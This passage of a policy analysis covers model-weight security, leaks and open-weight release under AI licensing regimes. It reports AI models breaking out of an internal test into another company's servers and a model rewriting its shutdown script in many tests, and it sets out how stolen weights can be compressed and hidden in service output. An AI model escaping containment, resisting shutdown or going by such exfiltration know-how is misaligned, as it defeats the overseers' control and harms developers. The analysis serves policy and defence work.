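Brown and colleagues got their best result from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They reduced its weights from 16 bits each to 1.15, which they describe as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. They then repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random guessing gives about 25%.

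A larger model lost more, as the table shows, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison is not quite fair to the method.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a thief might compress a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold. This figure has much weaker support, because they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test what the resulting model could do. They find signs that larger models compress better by this measure, which would be bad news for frontier developers if larger models also kept more of their ability when compressed.

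The 16-fold figure probably overstates what a thief would gain with some current models, because developers already store them in compact form. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. Compressing them to 1.15 bits each would shrink the files only about fourfold.

Brown and colleagues show how compression affects a data limit by modeling an attacker who is already inside the system and has to hide the stolen data in the service's ordinary output. The target is a model of about 3.6 terabytes, the estimated size of GPT-4. The times below come from their formula and the largest amounts of hidden data they consider plausible.

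| What the service sends to users | Time for the full model | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. An attacker copying the full model from the text-only service would then have about a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights 32-fold raises this to 83%. Both the detection rate and the amount of compression are assumptions, and Brown and colleagues call the compression extreme. Their calculation also doesn't account for a more active attacker being easier to notice. The exact odds therefore mean little, but the comparison between services is useful. Sending images and voice can help a thief even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers keep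 the weights on separate servers from those that produce the final images and sound, so that the connection to the weights needs to carry much less data.

They also tested three defences that change the weights themselves. The first was extra training, which made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The second kept rearranging the weights, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues could easily undo this for a single layer of a model, although recovering the whole model looked much harder.

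The third defence, a forensic watermark, did best. It hides a pattern in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it remained fully readable after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark cannot stop a theft. It helps only if the developer later obtains the stolen weights, which may never happen if a state uses them in secret.

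A training-only regime probably wouldn't catch a thief who compresses a stolen model and then has to repair it. If the same proportion held for a frontier model that took 10^26 operations to train, the repair would take about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, which is below even the limit of 10^23 that Scher and colleagues propose for fine-tuning.

### Whether developers can stop states

Ladish thinks companies need SL5 because the most capable states are likely to make leading AI developers a priority target. The talk's main examples are organisations that failed to protect their secrets despite having strong reasons to do so. Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by first breaching less secure companies among its many contractors. They also took 22 million records from the US government office that handled security clearances.

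Ladish thinks the main obstacle is incentives. Companies' desire to protect valuable property might get them to SL3 or perhaps SL4. Ladish roughly guesses that SL5 might cost a third of a developer's budget, and if only one company spent that much, it would fall behind the others. Ladish also cited an interim version of RAND's work as suggesting that the necessary research could take five years. Ladish still considers the problem quite solvable, because it requires money and government help but no new basic science.

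Others think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research so much that it isn't worth it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, answers them in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He concedes that attackers need to succeed only once and that the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He also concedes that strict security hinders research. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company divides its knowledge among separate teams, fewer people look at each problem. Requiring government security clearances would exclude many non-citizens on whom American developers depend.

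Brundage would focus security on model weights rather than research ideas, which employees carry in their heads when they change jobs. Weights are far too large to memorize, and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Researchers and customers can query a model, and even fine-tune it, through a controlled interface while the files stay in the data center. Brundage wants stealing the weights to cost much more than training a similar model, and expects governments and companies to make security cheaper by sharing research. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to help pay for protections that no single company could justify.

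Brundage cites cryptographic keys as evidence that this can work at scale. Some are worth billions of dollars and help secure the whole internet, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison shows that constant use and strong security are compatible, but model weights are harder to protect than keys. A key is tiny, and a simple dedicated device can use it without ever releasing it, whereas a model's weights have to be loaded into the memory of many chips running complicated software that changes all the time. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while chips process it, might narrow this difference. However, RAND considered it not ready for production in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems in 2026.

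On balance, Brundage is more convincing than the pessimists on whether strong protection for weights is possible in principle, since they have not shown why a well-designed interface must fail. Ladish's worry about incentives has also held up well. Anthropic loosened its commitments in 2026 because it might fall behind, which is almost exactly the problem Ladish described.

Even a modest slowdown can have a large effect on competition. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its closest rival and otherwise moves at the same speed. If security slows its research by 20%, it loses about 2.4 months of progress a year, and its lead is gone in 20 months. With a 50% slowdown, the lead lasts eight months. Brundage thinks no company could accept a loss like that.

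This slowdown in research matters less under a strict regime than in an open market. If the law required every licensed developer to meet the same security standard, none would fall behind another by meeting it. And if the regime is meant to slow AI development, slower research is hardly an objection. It is still a serious objection for a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead of a foreign rival outside the regime.

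### Security and the race between states

Strong security could also make states race harder. If a rival can steal a powerful model soon after its developer finishes it, coming first brings only a short advantage and coming second is not a disaster. Strong security makes the advantage last, so each state has more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing.

This argument applies only to security that can stop states. Criminals and disgruntled employees are not trying to build the next frontier model, so the argument is no reason to stop at SL2. It also assumes that a state expecting to steal the winner's model will wait. A cautious government might not rely on theft, which could fail and would not equip it to train the next model.

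Theft can also make a race worse. A developer with a secure lead can use some of it for testing, but one that expects its model to be stolen may feel that it has no time to spare. The thief gets a frontier model without having done the work of making it safe. Ladish thinks that governments willing to steal a model are probably under pressure and unlikely to use it carefully.

Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger. The case for security is stronger when the rivals have agreed to limit training, because the agreement itself restrains the race. Theft would then damage the agreement by giving one party a model it had promised not to train.

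### A stolen model under a training-only regime

A theft usually gives the weights to one capable organisation. The attackers most likely to get past a well-defended developer are states, which have the chips to run the model and little reason to share it. This is less harmful than publication, which lets anyone have a copy, but the thief may be the government that the rules were meant to keep from having such a model. A criminal group might instead sell the weights or post them online, and they could then spread as widely as those of a published model.

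The thief's copy also comes without the developer's safeguards, and the thief may be able to remove even the refusals trained into the model. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief is also free of the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

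If nobody detects the theft, the regulator still has an accurate record of the training runs it approved but a wrong idea of who holds the resulting models. Under an international agreement, inspectors could visit every data center in the thief's country and correctly report that it had done no illegal training. The government that lost the weights also could not threaten the thief with a penalty, which is how Gekker and colleagues would like the United States to deter theft. Even when US officials are confident they know who carried out an attack, they often find it hard to prove in public.

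Newer models will gradually overtake a single stolen model. But an attacker that stays inside a developer's systems for years, as RAND says many do, could take each new model as the developer finishes it. The attacker would stay close to the frontier without large training runs of its own, so limits on training would do little to hold it back. Each stolen copy would also be on computers that no regulator inspects, where another attacker could steal it.

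## Leaks and unauthorised copies

Model weights can leak without anyone breaking through the developer's defences, because one person who already holds a copy can pass it on. That person may work for the developer, or for a cloud company, evaluator or customer that received the weights from it. The developer therefore depends on everyone it has trusted with a copy.

### How copies multiply

Developers make many copies of a model before the public hears of it. Besides the copies on the training chips, they save the intermediate versions that Barnett describes, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a crash. A 90-day run that saved a checkpoint every hour would produce 2,160 of them. Developers don't have to keep them all, but one from the last days of the run can be nearly as capable as the finished model. It may also date from before the developer trained the model to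 refuse dangerous requests, in which case anyone who obtained it would not need to undo that training.

More copies appear when the model goes into service. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, so a service that used 64,000 chips in groups of 64 would hold 1,000 complete copies in memory, plus the stored files the chips load them from.

Some copies also leave the developer's premises. Developers rent data centers from cloud companies, and some let those companies sell access to their models. Outside evaluators can run many tests through the developer's servers, but they may need the weights to fine-tune the model or study its internal calculations. A business customer may want a copy on its own machines to keep confidential data in-house.

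Each authorised copy is another place the weights can leak from, but the risk depends more on who can reach the copies than on how many there are. A thousand copies in one data center share the same guards and access rules. But a copy sent to a small partner is protected only by that partner's security, and the developer may not know which of the partner's employees can open the files.

### Meta's LLaMA

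Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. Even the strict agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have allowed a training run of this size, with approval.

Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply to Meta for the weights, and Meta decided case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. But successful applicants received the files themselves, so Meta then had to rely on them to keep to the terms.

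On 3 March, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted a torrent link to the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people who have downloaded a file pass pieces of it on to others. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents soon offered the model. At 16 bits per weight, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes, which takes under 20 minutes to transfer over a 1-gigabit connection. One user asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a website for sharing software.

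Meta may have been able to find out whose copy had leaked. According to Analytics India Magazine, "llamanon", the user who posted the files, had left in an identifier meant for tracing leaks. The magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted on this in the first few days, and the torrent was still working.

Meta tried to remove copies from ordinary websites. On 6 March 2023 it sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models, which complied. On 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights automatically. Meta named one repository (a project's collection of files) and asserted that most or all of the copies other users had made of it were also infringing. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The program's author filed a counter-notice at the end of the month, denying any infringement.

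These requests made the weights harder to find but could not recall them, because a torrent keeps working as long as enough users share it, even if website operators delete their copies. The requests also had the most effect on people who were inclined to follow the rules anyway. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned a small version of LLaMA to follow instructions, creating a model they called Alpaca. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, they withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Meanwhile, anonymous users were sharing the original LLaMA weights.

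In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that the company should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on its own servers instead. Meta had already told Vice that it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers, but acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

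The senators were right that the leak was predictable. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%. To lower that to 10%, Meta would have needed people with about a one-in-9,500 chance each, and no vetting procedure can measure trustworthiness that precisely. Keeping the model on Meta's servers would have avoided the problem but somewhat hindered research that requires the weights.

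### Mistral's leaked model

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way, although it had given copies to only a few selected customers. It had made the model in 2023 by retraining Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, whose weights Meta had published.

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, without saying where they came from. VentureBeat reported that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests.

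The leaked copy was quantised, meaning compressed to fewer bits per weight. Within days another user had posted an unquantised version, so anyone trying to remove the model would have had to look for two different sets of files.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mensch did not ask for its removal but joked on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder reported no sign that Mistral planned to have the files taken down.

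Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer can download the files and read such a mark after a public leak, but not after a secret theft. The mark might show which customer's copy had leaked, though only once the files were already public, and the fear of being identified might deter some employees.

Both cases are better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of how hard a government would try to stop them. Mistral had moved on to better models, and Meta published Llama 2 less than five months after the LLaMA leak, so neither company had much reason to chase every copy. If a leaked model could help someone build a weapon, the authorities could threaten prosecution and seize computers, as well as send copyright notices. That would probably deter many casual users, but it would do much less about people who had already downloaded the weights and kept quiet.

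### Unauthorised access without the weights

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, in which members of a private group on the chat service Discord started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group, which included an Anthropic contractor, guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

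The group reportedly used the model without obtaining its weights, so this was an access breach, although the headline called it a leak. The consequences for a developer are very different from those of weights escaping.

| | Access breach | Weight escape |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders have | Use of the model | Their own copy of the model |
| Where the model runs | On the developer's or an authorised host's machines | On any suitable machine |
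| Whether the developer can record use | Yes | No |
| Whether the developer can end it | Yes, by closing the route or switching the model off | No |

A developer that can end a breach may not do so promptly. The Discord group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. But the developer can still end the breach, as Anthropic showed two months later when it shut down its two most advanced models.

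A breach that gives an intruder access to a model but not its weights can still do lasting harm. An intruder who uses the model to find a security flaw will still know about the flaw after losing access, and can save the model's answers to train another model. However, the intruder cannot fine-tune a private copy to remove the model's refusals, or keep using the model after the developer cuts off access.

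In an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez, the security executive David Lindner said the breach was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China must have done so already. That is plausible, but it is a guess. Even if China does have access, that would be little evidence that it has the weights, since people allowed to use a model through an interface normally cannot download it.

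AI systems themselves could also make unauthorised copies of weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's servers. Neither OpenAI (2026) nor Hugging Face, as quoted by The Record, reported that the models took any weights.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

No test can show that every copy of a model's leaked weights has been deleted. After an access breach, though, a developer can check that the intruders' accounts no longer work. Someone can easily prove they have the weights by running the model, but they can offer only indirect evidence of having deleted them, such as an empty drive, a log of deleted files or a sworn statement.

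A cooperative holder may still miss a copy. Computer systems make automatic backups, and an employee may have copied the model to another server for a test and then changed jobs. If 50 organisations agree to delete a model, and each independently has a 98% chance of finding every copy it made, the chance that all 50 succeed is only 36%. Even if they do, nobody outside can tell that no copy survives.

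Software can search for known files by their fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code completely, so a search for the original would miss a quantised or fine-tuned version. An altered version of the leaked Mistral model appeared within days.

Encryption helps only if every copy is encrypted and the developer alone holds the key. The developer can then make all the copies useless by destroying the key, without having to find them. But a chip has to decrypt the weights, at least internally, to run the model, and anyone who has saved a readable copy no longer needs the key. The developer would also have to prove that it had kept no spare key. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" even for a model that has never left its developer.

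### Limited and public leaks

Barnett distinguishes weights shared with a limited group from weights posted publicly and downloaded by thousands of people. In the first case, the authorities might be able to stop further spread by identifying who received the files, ordering those people to stop sharing them, and seizing the machines that hold them. Once thousands of unknown people in many countries have downloaded the files, the authorities have no list of holders to work from.

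Even in the limited case, Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied the weights further. The authorities could therefore reduce the number of holders but never be sure it had reached zero. This would still be worth doing if the danger grows with the number of holders, for instance because only a few of them would misuse the model, but worth much less if a single hostile holder could cause a catastrophe.

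The authorities would also have very little time. In the Mistral case, a link reached 4chan on the day the files first appeared. If ten people had a model and every holder passed it to one new person a day, 1,280 people would have it after a week. Few people have the server needed to run a frontier model, so it would spread more slowly among those who could use it, but anyone with a large enough drive can store the files and pass them on.

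Authorities have the best chance of containing a leak when few people have the files, but they are also least likely to hear about such a leak in time. LLaMA and miqu-1-70b became known as leaks because somebody posted them publicly. If a customer's employee had quietly given the files to a friend or sold them to one buyer, the developer might never have learned of it.

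## Voluntary release of open weights

A developer can also choose to publish its weights. On 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI put the full weights of Kimi K3 online for anyone to download, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. This made the weights available worldwide on the first day, without a hack or an insider leak.

Published weights are also easier to use than stolen ones. A thief may get a compressed copy without instructions and cannot easily ask for help, whereas anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can follow public instructions for running it. Where the licence allows, cloud companies can openly sell access to a published model, so people without suitable chips can use it too.

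For a regulator, one advantage of release over theft is that it happens in public. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as an online service from 16 July, 11 days before it published the weights. British and American government evaluators tested the model in that period and reported their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They knew who had trained the model, roughly what it could do and when the weights would appear.

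### Licences that cover only training

Suppose a regulator checks a developer's security and approves a training run of 10^26 operations, and its inspectors confirm that the developer used only the approved chips. A month after training ends, the developer publishes the weights. This doesn't breach its licence, because the security checks covered access by outsiders and no condition barred the developer from publishing. People everywhere can now run the model on hardware that the regime does not control.

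Once a developer has published a model's weights, the regulator cannot bring back the copies by refusing the developer's next licence. The licence therefore has to require a second approval before publication, as *Certified Safe* proposes. This approval should treat an online service and a download differently, because a developer can switch off a service. A low enough cap on training compute avoids the problem, since developers then have no dangerous model to publish.

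The EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations also apply to models offered for download, but developers do not need a licence to publish them. Many good open models fall below that threshold. The table uses training estimates and scores from Epoch AI's database. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated operations | ECI score |
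|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with perhaps an eightieth to a ninetieth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates for the two closed models speculative, and the margins of error on all four scores overlap. Even so, a developer could publish the weights of a model close to the previous summer's frontier without reaching the European or Californian compute threshold. Only Scher and colleagues' proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped these two open models.

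### How far open models lag behind

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than earlier open models had. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the company Arena's leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. It tied with Sol in Arena's broader text ranking.

Western companies have since published large models as well. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65% on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 85%.

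Epoch AI has the most carefully explained measure of the overall lag. Its researchers found that open models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

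The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Open models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones. The comparison also leaves out closed models that companies have not released.

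The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The most recent figures are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Lag |
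|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI's range reflects two kinds of test. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a closed model from the previous November. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's later figure, published on 16 October, comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

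### When a release defeats the regime

Releasing a model's weights defeats a training-only regime only if the model has the abilities the regime exists to contain. Publishing a model that designs excellent websites does not undermine a regime meant to prevent engineered pandemics. A model's harmless and dangerous abilities can differ widely. Kimi K3 was first in Arena's website ranking when UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly below the newest frontier models in their preliminary cyber tests.

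Weaker models can still do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the web browser Firefox to build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish fixes before sending them to users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. A regime meant to keep that level of skill in few hands has already failed, but one meant to prevent human extinction probably has not, if Barnett is right that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous.

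The lag gives governments some warning. UK AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had observed. With a lag of six or seven months, an open model of similar skill would appear in October or November. The average lag is a poor guide to when any one ability will reach open models, but a regulator that tests the leading closed models can at least learn which abilities developers may soon be able to publish, and then has a few months to decide whether they should.

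### Why developers publish weights

Publishing an expensive model makes more business sense for a company that is behind than for the leader. Customers who will pay for the best model go to the leader anyway, while a free download attracts users and gets other companies to build products around the model. The drawback is that competitors can run the same model and charge less. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), a study of Chinese open models, concludes that companies are trying many ways of earning money from them and that nobody knows which will last.

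By this reasoning, a company has less reason to publish its models' weights as it approaches the frontier. Meta published its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark an ECI score of 155.1, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, the best open model released that month. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but not Qwen 3.6 Plus. Kimi K3 is an exception, so a regulator can't rely on commercial caution alone.

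Open weights have considerable public benefits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips commonly used for AI. Elsewhere, an organisation may have to choose between sending its data abroad and running a smaller open model on an ordinary server. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says professionals also use open models to analyse sensitive data and carry out authorised security tests.

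Most of these uses do not require the most capable models. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records on its own computers does not need a model that can design pathogens. Security research is harder to accommodate because defenders may need the same capabilities as attackers.

### The American dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3 started a political dispute in Washington before its weights were public. Its launch prompted a push for restrictions, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation. Security analysts had been worried for some time. In June, *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, had counted at least seven Chinese developers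 that release formidable systems with open weights.

On 24 July, 77 organisations replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The list later grew to more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They argued that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and prevent customers from depending on one supplier. They also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

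On safety, the signatories mainly argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They added that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, a failure at one of them affects many people.

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and set out two worries.

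The greater danger is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression. Open weights have little to do with this danger. Amodei points out that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and shares only with the Chinese army and security services.

Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, whatever country they come from, because developers can hardly monitor their use and cannot withdraw them. But banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, since people planning such attacks are unlikely to work for legitimate American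 businesses.

Amodei would instead keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from universities and startups would be exempt. The tests would work only if China took part, which Amodei thinks is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

Both sides have money at stake. Chip makers and cloud companies earn more when customers run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says this was never his goal.

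The main disagreement is over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its servers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

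The answer probably depends on how quickly a defence reaches the people who need it. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but the Firefox attacks exploited even that short delay. Defenders are much worse off in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. The letter's argument from software security is therefore of little use for judging biological risk.

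### Whether a ban could work

People who disagree about whether a ban on Chinese models could be enforced often have different bans in mind. The American government could probably stop large companies from using the models, since these companies have lawyers and auditors and could lose contracts. It could also order American websites and cloud providers to stop hosting the files, though people could probably still share them by torrent, as they did after the LLaMA leak. Neither measure would do much to stop criminals from using copies saved on a portable drive.

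A ban on publishing new models is easier to enforce than a ban on models already online, because few companies can train a frontier model and each has offices, staff and a government that can give it orders. Gomes argues that no single country can contain the spread of open models, which is right about models already online and about countries acting alone. The argument is less convincing if the United States and China act together, since they control most of the computing power behind frontier systems. The release of Chinese models therefore depends mainly on what the Chinese government permits.

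Beijing has so far permitted many open releases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, said he was surprised that it still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Kimi K3, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Tech Policy Press quotes China's leader, Xi Jinping, as urging openness and sharing in a speech on AI that same month. But Xi's next point was the need for security and control. Meinhardt and Nong had already warned that government support for open models might not last.

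In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and includes a promise of simpler licensing for open-source exports.

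The exemption is sensible, since a government cannot usefully control the export of files that anyone can download. But if new open-source exports of a listed technology need a licence, even a simple one, Chinese officials could refuse to let a developer publish a dangerous model. They may seldom use this power, since the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Even so, it would let the state decide after training whether the weights can be released, which a training-only regime does not.

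### Tiered release

A developer can take a middle course between a ban and complete freedom by widening access to a model in steps as it learns more about the risks. It might begin with its own online service, then give copies to a few vetted organisations, and publish the weights last. The order matters because the developer can reverse only the early steps. Copies given to vetted organisations can still leak, as LLaMA's weights did.

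No American rule requires such steps. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open ones. This gap is odd because a developer can still restrict a closed model if it finds a problem after release.

The most detailed example comes from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. On 3 December 2026, it released a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. The summary reaffirmed the company's commitment to open weights but set conditions for publishing its most capable models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that offering a model online and releasing it for download now need separate approvals, so a model may qualify for one and not the other.

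DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones. It keeps the areas separate because a model that is mediocre overall might still be the most dangerous in one of them. It then assigns the model to one of three tiers based on the results.

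| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, but short of the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
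| L3 | Level with the closed frontier or beyond it | The L2 approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the remaining risk. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the fullest Chinese account of the policy, that for L2 models the company prioritizes protections that still work after release. That excludes most of the protections an online service relies on, such as filters on its servers.

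For the same reason, DeepSeek will turn those filters off when it tests any model it intends to publish. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Someone who tested only the online service would have badly underestimated how often the downloaded model does this.

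The policy's main weakness is that its first test compares a model with other models. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on some measure of biological skill and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 belongs in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is no less dangerous. This makes some sense, since a model adds little risk when a better one is already public, but if every developer followed the rule, the least careful developer would decide what the others could publish.

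DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. According to 程, the company's risk estimates must record both a model's cumulative contribution to a danger and what it adds beyond existing models. A fixed limit for all three tiers would be a firmer safeguard.

Outsiders will also find the policy hard to check. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises like these when safety conflicts with profit. A licensing authority could adopt the tiers but would have to apply them itself.

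### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different case against restriction. If governments limit access to open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial tools, smuggled hardware and providers in countries with weaker rules. Restriction could then leave governments knowing less about how people use AI without making anyone much safer.

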